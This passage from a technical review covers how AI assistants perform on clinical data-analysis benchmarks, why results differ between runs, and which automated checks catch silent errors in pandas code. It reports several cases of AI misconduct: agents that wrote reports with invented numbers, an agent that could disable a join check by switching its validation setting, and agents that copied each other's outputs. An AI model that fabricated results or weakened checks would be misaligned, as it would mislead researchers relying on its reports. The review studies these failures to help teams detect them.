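Another part of CodeClinic simulates monitoring. Every four hours for two days, the model decides whether to escalate a patient's care, for a total of 13 decisions per stay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76.2% of the time but made all 13 decisions correctly in only 34.0% of stays. If its errors had been independent, it would have made all 13 correctly in about 3% of stays (0.762¹³), so the errors must have been concentrated in certain patients. A program that always escalated would have been right about as often as the model, because "escalate" was the right decision at 77% of the checkpoints in the full test set.

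*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, October 2026) was a stricter test that required whole tables instead of single answers. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild intensive-care variables for MIMIC-IV and another US database, eICU. The 28 tasks had reference tables of 41,296 to more than 4 million rows. Each model attempted each task five times with written guidance and five times without. The guidance, which two clinicians had reviewed, covered rules, item codes, time windows and the handling of missing values.

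| | without guidance | with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| runs that passed every check | 13 of 280 (4.6%) | 25 of 280 (8.9%) |

A table passed only if it had the right columns and rows, and enough matching values in every scored column. The average share of matching values, a less strict measure, rose by 13.6 percentage points with guidance. Guidance had almost no effect on whether the models returned the right rows.

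Ill and colleagues then tested which part of the guidance helped. Guidance written for a different task had no effect. On eight tasks, a complete statement of the clinical rules, without item codes or database instructions, raised the average match by 16.2 points. The full guidance added only 2.4 more, which could be chance. For these models, missing definitions mattered more than unfamiliar tables, which is encouraging because a research team can write down its definitions.

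The reference for M4Bench is public research code, not a clinical gold standard. When calculating one organ failure score, the code treats a missing measurement as zero, the value for a healthy organ. A model that left the value missing would lose marks, even though that might be the better choice. The low pass rates therefore show that the models rarely reproduced the reference completely, but they don't measure how often the models were clinically wrong.

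### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The results for two Claude models show how much a score depends on the test:

| model | task | a success means | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | descriptive statistics | the value matches Stata's under either definition of a quartile | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | CodeClinic questions | one answer is within 1% | 53.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | CodeClinic monitoring | all 13 decisions are right | 34.0% |
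| Sonnet 5 | EPITRAP | the query avoids one known error | 62–84% |
| Sonnet 5 | SleuthBench, faults | the answer identifies the planted fault | 77.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | SleuthBench, relationships | the answer identifies the planted relationship | 18.8% |

On SleuthBench's data-fault task, the best and worst of six models score only 9 points apart. Sonnet 5's score differs by 59 points between that task and the one on relationships. A ranking of models based on scores from different papers would therefore mostly reflect differences between the tests.

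The results differ partly because some tests score single values and others score whole tables. An assistant that gets 95% of values right could pass almost every single-value question and fail almost every whole-table task, unless the scoring allows some wrong cells, as RRBench's does. The tests also give models different amounts of information. BioDSBench's later tasks include correct code for the earlier steps, whereas CodeClinic's models had to work out the definitions themselves.

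Error rates also depend on how the questions were chosen. Jia and colleagues kept only patterns that a program could detect, and Ziletti and colleagues wrote every question to contain a trap, so neither set is a sample of what clinical researchers ask. Comparisons within one test, such as agents against a fixed sequence on the EPITRAP questions, are safer because the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same.

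### The trend, and which errors remain

BioDSBench comes closest to showing change over time, with success on its hard tasks rising from at most 15% in 2024 to about half in the 2026 publication. The other tests use different tasks, so comparing their results does not give a rate of improvement. Together, the tests suggest that by mid-2026 leading models could calculate reliably on a clean table and found most data faults when a question pointed to them. The models still failed often when the answer depended on a clinical definition or on several linked steps. None of these tests, not even M4Bench, includes a model released since September 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

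The remaining errors appear harder to see. In BioDSBench, most wrong solutions already ran without crashing in 2024. When models revised their code, they fixed many of the errors that had caused crashes, such as references to nonexistent columns, so a larger share of the remaining failures were scripts that ran but gave the wrong result. In BioDSA-1K, however, 13% to 42% of the agents' pieces of code still crashed, depending on the method.

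*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) measured failures that occurred without any error from the agent's tools. GPT-5.4 failed this way on 20.2% of clearly worded requests about patient records and 42.4% of noisy versions. Examples included misinterpreting the number of procedures, losing the order of events and choosing the wrong hospital stay. In each case, the agent could find relevant records but did not apply the conditions in the request.

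A growing share of silent errors among the failures does not mean that there are more of them. Suppose two assistants each receive 100 requests:

| assistant | right | crashed | silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| older | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| newer | 80 | 2 | 18 |

Silent errors fall from 30 with the older assistant to 18 with the newer one, but their share of all failures rises from half to 90%. Of the results that reach the researcher, 43% are wrong with the older assistant (30 of 70) and 18% with the newer one (18 of 98). The newer assistant is clearly better, but a smaller share of its failures are crashes that users can see. Users may therefore check its work less often, even though almost one result in five is wrong.

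## Measuring reproducibility

A team can repeat an analysis in two ways. Rerunning the saved code on the same data tests computational reproducibility. Repeating the request so that the assistant writes new code tests consistency across runs.

Researchers do not all use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" in the same way. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) follows draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and uses "repeatability" for agreement between runs under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement under different conditions, such as a reworded prompt. A published reproducibility score therefore means little without a description of which conditions stayed the same.

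### Why saved code can give a different result

Random numbers are the simplest cause of results that change between runs. A script that draws 100 controls with `df.sample(100)` selects different patients each time unless it fixes the random seed, for example with `random_state=1`. Multiple imputation and many machine-learning methods need a fixed seed for the same reason.

Ties are harder to notice. Suppose P06 had two HbA1c tests on the same day in August, with results of 9.3 and 9.1, and the script sorts by date and keeps each patient's last row. By default, `sort_values()` does not guarantee the order of tied rows, and a database query without a sorting instruction may return rows in a different order each time. The cohort mean could therefore be 8.7 or 8.6, depending on which result is kept. Sorting by date and then by a unique test number makes the order consistent.

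In a notebook, the analyst can run blocks of code (cells) in any order and more than once. A cell that converts weights from pounds to kilograms turns 198 lb into 89.8 kg. If the analyst runs the cell again by accident, the weight becomes 40.7 kg, which is possible for a frail adult. The saved notebook contains the cell only once, so anyone who runs the notebook from the top gets 89.8 kg. Restarting the notebook and running every cell in order before saving the results exposes this problem.

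Scripts can also overwrite their input data. If a script removes each patient's first visit and saves the table under the original file name, the next run removes the second visit. Making the raw file read-only prevents this.

AI agents sometimes report numbers that no code produced. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out about 5,000 analyses of three non-clinical datasets. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. In the main study, a second model read the full record of each run, and 67% of the runs passed its checks. Reasons for failure included inventing output, estimating the wrong quantity and giving no measure of uncertainty. When the researchers prompted agents to look for support for the hypothesis, about half of the runs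 failed, compared with 21% to 23% of the other runs.

A rerun may not expose an invented number. If the assistant types `means = [8.7, 7.9]` into a plotting script without calculating those values, the script will still draw the same plot every time. To catch this, someone has to trace each reported number to a calculation in the log.

### How pandas 3 changes older code

A new version of a library can change a result even when the script and data are identical. Version 3 of pandas changed several defaults, so code that worked in 2025 may now give another answer. The most important changes in pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026) and in the notes for version 3.1 are:

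| change | version | possible effect on older code |
|---|---|---|
| a column taken from a table behaves as a copy | 3.0 | changes to the column no longer reach the table |
| text columns have their own type | 3.0 | cleaning loops that look for the type "object" skip them |
| pandas stores most dates in microseconds, not nanoseconds | 3.0 | dates converted to integers are 1,000 times smaller, so a follow-up of 365 days can become 0.365 |
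| `groupby()` omits categories that have no rows | 3.0 | groups with a count of zero disappear from a table |
| some text patterns recognise only unaccented letters | 3.0, reversed in 3.1 | `M\w+re` misses "Ménière" |
| `read_csv()` with `dtype="category"` detects numbers | 3.1 | patient "00417" becomes 417 |
| group sums and means use a faster method | 3.1 | the last few digits may differ |

The first change can bring back P07's placeholder zero. In this script, `older` and `type2` mark the same patients as before:

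```python
df["hba1c"] = pd.to_numeric(df["hba1c"], errors="coerce")
h = df["hba1c"]
h[h == 0] = float("nan")
print(df.loc[older & type2, "hba1c"].mean())
```

With the default settings of pandas 2, `h` and `df` share the same data, so the third line also removes the zero from `df` and the script prints 8.7. In pandas 3, the line changes only `h`, so the zero stays in `df` and the script prints 5.8 without an error or warning. Writing `df.loc[df["hba1c"] == 0, "hba1c"] = float("nan")` works in both versions.

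The opposite mistake can happen on a hospital server that still runs pandas 2. An assistant's code written for pandas 3 might modify a selected column for a plot, which leaves the original table unchanged in pandas 3 but can alter it in pandas 2, affecting every later step.

The pandas team recommends upgrading to version 2.3 and removing all warnings before moving to version 3. The default warnings are not enough for the script above, but pandas' *Copy-on-Write (CoW)* describes a stricter setting for version 2, `pd.options.mode.copy_on_write = "warn"`, which flags every operation that the new copying rule will affect.

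Recording the pandas version alone is not enough either, because a script's results can depend on other installed packages that it never names. The problem with accented letters arose only where PyArrow was also installed. According to the pandas 3.1 notes, some builds of numexpr 2.14.1, an optional package that speeds up arithmetic, occasionally returned wrong results for large tables, such as a column of zeros, without raising an error.

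### The record to keep

A later reader needs enough information to rerun the code and to see how the assistant came to write it:

| item | what to save |
|---|---|
| prompt | every message, including corrections, and any files or standing instructions the assistant received |
| model | the exact version, the product or mode, and the date |
| settings | temperature, reasoning level, and the tools the assistant could use |
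| code | the final script and any earlier version that produced a reported result |
| environment | the versions of Python and of every installed package |
| data | a checksum of the raw file and the date of extraction |
| log | the commands that ran and everything they printed |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single cell, the checksum changes too. These lines print the Python version, the versions of pandas and its related packages, and the checksum:

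```python
import hashlib, sys
import pandas as pd
print(sys.version)
pd.show_versions()
print(hashlib.sha256(open("patients.csv", "rb").read()).hexdigest())
```

The command `pip freeze` lists the other installed Python packages. The log may contain patient records, so it needs the same protection as the data.

The record should include the prompt because small changes to it can alter the conclusion. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents whether simulated financial returns were predictable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a successful forecast in 32% of samples when one sentence added to the prompt described success as very unlikely, and in 61% of the same samples when the added sentence instead said that earlier research had found a real signal.

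A model's name may not identify the version used. OpenAI offered two of the models in that study only under undated names, so it could have changed the models without renaming them. Liu therefore repeated the original runs of both models alongside a later experiment instead of relying on the old results. If a vendor withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the request, but the saved code will still run.

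### Repeating the request

The most detailed test of repeated requests for pandas-style work is Cui and Alexander's, with its 480 attempts in sets of ten. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3, and the four temperatures were 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The data were 3,718 appointments to public bodies in New Brunswick between 2013 and 2024, in 12 yearly files, and the task had five steps:

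1. Combine the files.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had held the same position in the same organisation before.
3. Count appointments and reappointments for each organisation and year.
4. Fit a regression of the reappointment rate on the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

In one of the two prompt styles, the model received all five steps together and wrote a single Python script. In the other, it received five prompts in turn and wrote a script for each. Cui and Alexander then applied four measures:

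| measure | definition | result |
|---|---|---|
| completion | the code runs and produces the expected files | high for most models with the single prompt, often lower with five |
| validity | the output has the right columns, data types and ranges of values | high in almost every set-up |
| concordance | the output matches a human analysis exactly, after rounding | lowest at steps 2 and 3 |
| consistency | the share of the ten runs that match the most common output | below 100% in some set-ups, even at temperature zero |

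Splitting the work into five prompts reduced completion because a crash at one step stopped all later steps. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with the single prompt and none with five prompts, because it always gave the wrong file path at step 2.

The preprocessing differences mentioned earlier arose mainly at steps 2 and 3. Some scripts left out a file or read the years differently. Others broke ties in another order, which changed the record counted as the first appointment. The scripts also varied in how they handled the 1.5% of records with no organisation. The pandas function `duplicated()` treats two blanks as equal, whereas `groupby()` drops rows with a blank, so two reasonable scripts can count these records differently. A hospital team counting readmissions to the same ward would face the same choices if some records did not name the ward.

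Concordance was higher at the later steps, partly because the plot check tested only whether an image file existed. In addition, one different cell makes a whole table fail but may hardly change a rounded regression slope. The slopes still fell into distinct clusters, consistent with a few preprocessing choices separating the runs. A few single-prompt runs produced a result that a researcher could have reported as statistically significant, although the human analysis found no such relationship.

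The study covered one task, and the models wrote their code without seeing the results or revising it. Newer agents that can do both still vary. Liu ran three of them three times on each of 40 simulated datasets and compared their yes-or-no conclusions:

| model | all three runs agreed, no real signal | all three runs agreed, weak signal | chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
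| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |

The task was to judge weak statistical evidence, so these rates do not apply to counting patients. But they show that models released well after those in Cui and Alexander's test can reach opposite conclusions from the same data and prompt.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model can write different scripts from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A vendor's servers process many requests together, and the grouping can affect the order of addition, which can change which token is most probable.

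Such a difference usually has no effect. But if `>` and `>=` are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model generates, and the rest of the script then depends on that operator. This is a known source of variation, though Cui and Alexander did not test whether it caused the variation they found.

Some models also restrict the temperature setting. GPT-5-mini did not accept a custom temperature, so all of its runs used the default of 1. GPT-5.2 accepted one only with reasoning switched off. Even perfect repeatability would not make a model's code correct, because the model would repeat its mistakes.

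### Reproducing a result from the written method

Another test is whether someone else could get the same result from the assistant's description of its work. *AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this test with two models. An analyst model writes a workflow (a description of its steps), the code and an answer. An inspector model receives the workflow and basic context such as file locations, but not the code, and writes its own code from them. The analysis counts as reproducible if both scripts produce the same result.

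For the eight-patient table, the workflow "select older patients with type 2 diabetes and average their HbA1c" would probably fail because it does not define "older" or specify that zero means "not done". A workflow that gives the age limit, the diagnosis codes and the rule for zeros would let the inspector get 3 patients and a mean HbA1c of 8.7.

Zeng and colleagues tested five analysts and three inspectors on 1,032 questions from three sets of data-analysis tasks. On average, 64.4% of the reproducible analyses had the right answer, compared with 53.5% of the irreproducible ones, leaving out code that crashed. Reproducibility was therefore a useful but weak sign of correctness, since more than a third of the reproducible analyses were wrong.

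Missing steps or details caused half of the failures to reproduce a result. In another third, the workflow described something different from what the code did, such as another statistical test. In the remaining 17%, the workflow included steps or assumptions that were not in the code.

Asking for a replicable workflow helped, and letting the analyst revise its work after a failed inspection helped more. These are the shares of reproducible analyses on the hardest of the three sets, DiscoveryBench:

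| analyst | ordinary prompt | told to make the workflow replicable | revised after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.2% | 60.3% | 71.6% |

Two experienced human analysts scored 66.5% for reproducibility on the same questions, below o3-mini's best result. The models described their analyses well enough for others to repeat them, but none answered more than 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the humans. On another set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct answers but had the least reproducible workflows.

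The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting limitation, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake. If the workflow wrongly specifies `age > 65`, an inspector that follows it will reproduce the wrong count. The test is related to double programming, in which two people write the code separately, but here the second program is written from the first one's description instead of the study's plan.

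### Measuring agreement between runs

A team can measure consistency on its own data without a reference answer. It fixes the prompt and the number of runs, starts every run in a new session with an empty folder, and saves each run's patient list and estimate. Ten runs on the eight-patient table might give:

| runs | patients | mean HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | P02, P06, P07 | 8.7 |
| 2 | P06, P07 | 9.3 |
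| 1 | P02, P06, P07 | 5.8 |
| 1 | crashed | – |

With a row for each run in a table called `runs`, and the patient list stored as sorted text, the calculation is:

```python
done   = runs.dropna(subset=["mean"])
answer = done["patients"] + " / " + done["mean"].round(1).astype(str)
print(len(done) / len(runs))
print(answer.value_counts(normalize=True).max())
print(done["mean"].min(), done["mean"].max())
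```

The first number is the completion rate, 90%. The second, 67%, is Cui and Alexander's consistency measure, the share of finished runs that match the most common output (6 out of 9). The patient lists alone agree in 7 out of 9, so most of the disagreement comes from the cohort and the rest from the zero. The last line gives the range of the estimate, 5.8 to 9.3.

Studies with many runs often report the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. Here it would be zero even though three of the nine means differ from 8.7, because the middle half are all 8.7. With few runs, it is safer to report every result, or at least the lowest and highest.

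In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for tests that have reference answers. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is designed not to distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. It should therefore be reported alongside accuracy. Across 15 models and two general benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

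When repeated runs give widely different results, the cause is often a single analytic choice. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data. The agents' estimates of the yearly change in trading volume had an interquartile range of 10.69 percentage points, mainly because some measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 percentage points. A clinical team can look for such a choice by grouping its runs by cohort size or by the rule for missing values. If the spread disappears when the team specifies that choice in the prompt, the original request was ambiguous.

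The measure is valid only if the runs are kept separate. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output. In the main experiment, written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of results. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw five highly rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports.

By the formula for tests with no errors, up to 26% of future runs could still give a different answer after ten matching runs, and up to 63% could after three.

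### What voting can correct

When runs disagree, an obvious remedy is to take the majority answer. If each run is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. If all the runs make the same mistake on the same requests, voting changes nothing. The truth is probably somewhere between. Suppose every run misreads one request in ten, and independent slips bring each run's total error rate to 20%:

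| | one run | majority of three | majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent errors | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| half of the errors shared | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| all errors shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, no number of runs can bring the error rate below 10%. Voting removes occasional slips, such as forgetting the zero in one run out of nine, but not a misreading that the prompt leads to every time, like the boundary error that all six Chat and Code sessions made in the Moorfields study.

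Using different models may make shared errors less common. Gao and Xiao found that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each consistently favored certain measures, and Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. But models from different providers are trained on much of the same public code and would all receive the same ambiguous prompt.

### How much agreement is worth

The evidence on whether consistent runs are more often correct is mixed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined 1,140 runs of general tasks such as scheduling and data retrieval. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where they consistently used the same tools in the same order, and 61.2% where they did not. But Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility when older models answered medical questions. Neither study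 tested clinical tables, so a team has to use tasks with reference answers to measure how often its assistant is wrong when all its runs agree.

Agreement between separate runs shows that the result is not a one-off mistake and that this model tends to interpret this prompt in one way, but not that the study intended that interpretation. Disagreement is more informative because, as with two human analysts, it points to either a mistake or an incomplete definition.

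Researchers who repeat runs may also be tempted to report only the result they prefer. Bertran and colleagues warn that this is easy to do when defensible analyses take little effort to produce. The team should therefore decide on the number of runs and the rule for choosing an answer before it starts, and report the outcome of every run, including those that crashed.

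## Automated checks that catch silent errors

An automated check makes a silent error visible. The simplest in Python is an `assert` statement, which stops the script with an error message if a stated condition is false. Each check detects only certain errors, so an analyst needs several. This section presents them roughly in the order an analyst would add them, starting with the easiest.

### Counting patients after every step

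The first check is a table of how many patients remain after each step and why the others left. This loop prints the counts and the patients lost:

```python
steps = {"age recorded": df["age"].notna(),
         "aged 65 or over": df["age"] >= 65,
         "type 2 diabetes": df["diagnosis"].str.startswith("E11")}
kept = df
for name, rule in steps.items():
    passed = rule.loc[kept.index]
    print(name, passed.sum(), list(kept.loc[~passed, "id"]))
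    kept = kept[passed]
```

With the reasons added by hand, the eight-patient table gives:

| step | patients left | lost | reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| all records | 8 | – | – |
| age recorded | 7 | P04 | no age in the record |
| aged 65 or over | 6 | P01 | aged 64 |
| type 2 diabetes | 3 | P03, P05, P08 | other codes |

A reviewer has to compare the patients dropped at each step with the analysis plan. If a script starts with `dropna()`, the first step drops P02 as well as P04, although the plan contains no reason to exclude P02. With `age > 65`, the age step drops P01, P02 and P05. A list of 4,000 identifiers is too long to check by eye, so for a large table it is better to print the highest age among the patients dropped at the age step. That age should be 64, but with `age > 65` it would be 65.

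A count table doesn't show when a filter keeps patients it should have removed. The "not under 65" filter removes only P01 at the age step and keeps P04, whose age is blank. The resulting count looks normal unless the analyst already knows that an age is missing. The table should also count both rows and distinct patients, because a join can add rows without adding patients.

### Assertions about the table

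The next checks cover the number of rows, the identifiers, the required columns, the allowed values and the blanks:

```python
assert len(df) == 8 and df["id"].is_unique
assert {"age", "hba1c", "diagnosis", "smoker"} <= set(df.columns)
assert df["smoker"].dropna().isin(["yes", "no"]).all()

number = pd.to_numeric(df["hba1c"], errors="coerce")
erased = df.loc[number.isna() & df["hba1c"].notna(), "hba1c"]
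assert set(erased) <= {"<4.0"}
```

The last three lines compare missing values before and after the conversion to numbers. They let pandas turn "<4.0" into a blank, because the analyst knows about that entry, but stop the script if the conversion erases anything else, such as "7,2". A fall in the number of blanks also needs an explanation, and would reveal the recoding that turned P02's blank under `smoker` into a 0.

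Assertions can't show that an allowed value is the right one, so they miss placeholders such as the 9 on the pain scale.

### Checking joins

*Validating a merge*, a teaching text, recommends using both of the pandas options mentioned earlier on every join, first `validate` and then `indicator`:

```python
joined = cohort.merge(meds, on="id", how="left",
                      validate="one_to_one", indicator=True)
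print(joined["_merge"].value_counts())
```

If P06 has three prescriptions, `validate` stops the script. If P06 and P07 have one each and P02 has none, `validate` raises no error, but the printed counts show two patients in both tables and one only in the cohort.

An agent can disable the first check by changing it to `validate="many_to_many"`, which the pandas documentation says is allowed but does not result in checks. Neither option detects a wrong key. `validate` can also miss blank keys. If each table has exactly one row with a blank identifier, pandas joins the two rows and the identifiers still count as unique.

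### Schemas

A schema collects the rules for a table in one place, so the same rules can be checked after every step. Pandera is a Python library for defining schemas and checking tables against them. Pandera's *The Open-source Framework for Dataset Validation* recommends the import line used here. Assistants may write the older `import pandera as pa`, which now produces a warning.

```python
import pandera.pandas as pa
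schema = pa.DataFrameSchema({
    "id": pa.Column(str, unique=True),
    "age": pa.Column(float, pa.Check.ge(65)),
    "hba1c": pa.Column(float, [pa.Check.ge(3), pa.Check.lt(20)],
                       nullable=True),
    "diagnosis": pa.Column(str, pa.Check.str_matches(r"^E11")),
})
schema.validate(cohort, lazy=True)
```

With `lazy=True`, Pandera reports all failures together instead of stopping at the first. According to Pandera's *DataFrame Schemas*, every listed column is required and cannot contain blanks unless the schema permits them. This schema therefore rejects a cohort that includes P04. It also rejects a zero in the HbA1c column and a second row for P06.

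According to Pandera's *Validating with Checks*, the library removes blanks by default before it runs a check. With `nullable=True` on the age column, P04 passes the "65 or over" rule despite having no age. For a check on the whole table, such as one that compares two dates, Pandera leaves out every row with a blank in any column. These checks would therefore skip P02, which has a blank under `smoker`. Setting `ignore_na=False` keeps the blanks in.

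Some Pandera options change the data instead of checking them. `drop_invalid_rows=True` deletes rows that break a rule, and `add_missing_columns=True` creates columns that are missing. If the zero is still in the table, deleting invalid rows removes P07 and leaves 2 patients with a mean of 8.7. The checking tool has then produced a silent error, because the patient count is wrong even though the mean is right.

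### Comparing with known totals

A count that somebody else produced, such as one in a disease register, an annual report or an earlier paper on the same data, can expose mistakes in the analyst's understanding. If the hospital's diabetes register lists 3 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes, a result of 2 or 4 needs an explanation.

The two counts should match exactly if they use the same data release and definition; otherwise, only a large gap suggests an error. Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. The search for "diabetes", for example, found the right number of notes, 4, but two of them were wrong and it missed two others.

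Some checks can use a total from the table itself. The line `assert cohort.groupby("smoker").size().sum() == len(cohort)` fails if `groupby()` has dropped a patient whose `smoker` value is blank, as it does here with P02.

### Tests that need no right answer

Often nobody knows the correct count in advance, but a tester can still change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the count and check whether it stays the same. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* describes as running a program on related inputs and checking whether a known relationship holds between the outputs. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* recommends this method when a second independent program, the usual alternative, is hard to obtain.

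The tests need the analysis as a function:

```python
def analyse(df):
    older  = df["age"] >= 65
    type2  = df["diagnosis"].str.startswith("E11")
    cohort = df[older & type2].copy()
    h = pd.to_numeric(cohort["hba1c"])
    cohort["hba1c"] = h.replace(0, float("nan"))
    return cohort

def result(df):
    c = analyse(df)
    return len(c), c["hba1c"].count(), round(c["hba1c"].mean(), 6)

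base  = result(df)
extra = df[df["id"] == "P08"].assign(id="X1")
assert result(df.sample(frac=1)) == base
assert result(df.assign(note=float("nan"))) == base
assert result(pd.concat([df, extra], ignore_index=True)) == base
```

The first assertion shuffles the rows. It can expose a script that removes duplicate visits without sorting them first, but a single shuffle reverses the order of P06's two visits only half the time. Ten shuffles would all miss the problem about one time in a thousand. The rounding in `result()` prevents false alarms from differences in the last digits.

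Adding an empty column called `note` exposes scripts that call `dropna()`, which then deletes every row. Adding a copy of P08, who doesn't have diabetes, exposes scripts that let patients outside the cohort affect its results. For example, if a script fills P07's missing HbA1c with the average of everyone in the table, the copy changes the cohort mean from 8.32 to 8.29.

Similar relations appear in lists for testing machine-learning programs. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) includes reordering the columns and adding an uninformative one. But a relation can be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the method's perennial weakness, because people usually guess the relations. For example, if a study defines high HbA1c as the top tenth of all patients, adding a patient can legitimately change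 the result.

These tests detect only instability. A script with `age > 65` gives the same wrong answer however often someone shuffles the table.

### Boundary patients

Invented patients can test the definition itself. Each one sits on the edge of a rule, and the team decides from the plan how the script should treat them:

```python
edge = pd.DataFrame({
    "id":        ["T1", "T2", "T3", "T4", "T5"],
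    "age":       [65, None, 70, 70, 70],
    "hba1c":     ["8.0", "8.0", "8.0", "0", "8.0"],
    "diagnosis": ["E11.9", "E11.9", "E10.9", "E11.9", "E11.9"],
    "smoker":    ["no", "no", "no", "no", None],
})
out = analyse(edge)
assert set(out["id"]) == {"T1", "T4", "T5"}
assert out["hba1c"].count() == 2
```

Each patient tests one rule, so a misplaced patient points to the faulty line. T1 is exactly 65 and belongs in the cohort. T2 has no recorded age and T3 has type 1 diabetes, so both stay out. T4 never had the blood test, so T4 counts as a patient but not as a measurement. T5 has a missing value that doesn't affect the question.

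This check needs no real records, so a team can use it when the data agreement bars the assistant from the patient table. However, it covers only the cases somebody thought of. With these five patients, a team would not discover that the real file also contains codes written as `E119` or `e11.9`.

### Which check catches which error

The grid shows how the checks perform on five errors from the earlier sections. The last row repeats the `age > 65` script, but in a study whose written plan specifies "over 65" by mistake. The schema and the boundary patients follow the plan in every row.

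| error | count table | schema | join check | transformations | boundary patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age > 65` instead of `>=` | if it shows ages | no | – | no | yes |
| "not under 65" keeps a blank age | no | yes | – | no | yes |
| `dropna()` before selection | yes | no | – | yes | yes |
| join repeats P06 | yes | yes | yes | no | if one has two prescriptions |
| placeholder zero left in | no | yes | – | no | yes |
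| "over 65" in both plan and code | no | no | – | no | no |

The script in the last row passes every check because it does exactly what the plan requires, including leaving out T1, as the team expects. A register's count of people aged 65 or over would reveal the mistake, and a clinician who read the plan might notice it too, because neither the register nor the clinician's judgment depends on the plan's wording.

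Boundary patients catch the most errors in this grid, but the comparison is unfair because it is easy to invent test patients that catch five errors when the errors are known in advance.

### Measuring the checks with planted errors

A fairer way to measure the checks is to take a correct script, plant errors that the checks' author has not seen, and count how many the checks catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) automatically planted 20,006 errors in pandas' own code by changing comparison signs, arithmetic, logical connectors, constants and returned values.

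A hospital team can do the same on a small scale. Here, `analysis.py` contains the correct function and its import line, and `passes()` runs one kind of check and returns true if nothing fails:

```python
source = open("analysis.py").read()
edits = [(">= 65", "> 65"), ('"E11"', '"E1"'),
         ("replace(0,", "replace(-9,")]
for old, new in edits:
    space = {}
    exec(source.replace(old, new), space)
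    print(old, "->", new, passes(space["analyse"]))
```

On the eight-patient table, the schema catches two of the three errors, the boundary patients catch all three, and the transformations catch none.

Not every edit is useful. Changing `older & type2` to `older | type2` lets "<4.0" into the conversion, so the script crashes and the error isn't silent. Changing `startswith` to `contains` doesn't change the output on this table. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) discarded planted errors that crashed the program or left its output unchanged. An error that leaves the output unchanged is worth examining before it is discarded, because the test data may lack a patient for whom the right and wrong code give different results.

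The team also has to run the checks on correct scripts to find false alarms, preferably using several scripts written by different people and applied to different extracts. For example, `assert cohort["age"].min() == 65` catches a script that uses `> 65` instead of `>= 65` in a large cohort, but it also fails on a correct script if a small cohort contains nobody aged 65.

Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Their program, NBTest, runs a notebook 30 times, records properties such as the number of rows and the mean of each column, and writes assertions that allow for the variation it saw. They planted errors in 585 public notebooks, mostly about non-clinical data. A higher confidence setting gives the assertions a wider tolerance:

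| confidence setting | planted errors caught | share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 71% | 0.4% |

The share of false alarms is probably an overestimate, since many of those that Yao and colleagues inspected were real problems. Still, at the loosest confidence setting, 0.5, an assertion failed in about 3% of runs on unchanged notebooks. With 37 assertions per notebook, about two runs in three would raise at least one false alarm if the failures were independent, and analysts who see that many will stop reading them.

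NBTest caught 87% of the errors that added blanks and 82% of those that repeated rows, but these faults are cruder than a missing equals sign. Its assertions are also reliable only if the current notebook is right, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. If someone ran NBTest on the script that leaves P07's zero in, it would record 5.8 as the expected mean and report an error when a colleague corrected the mistake.

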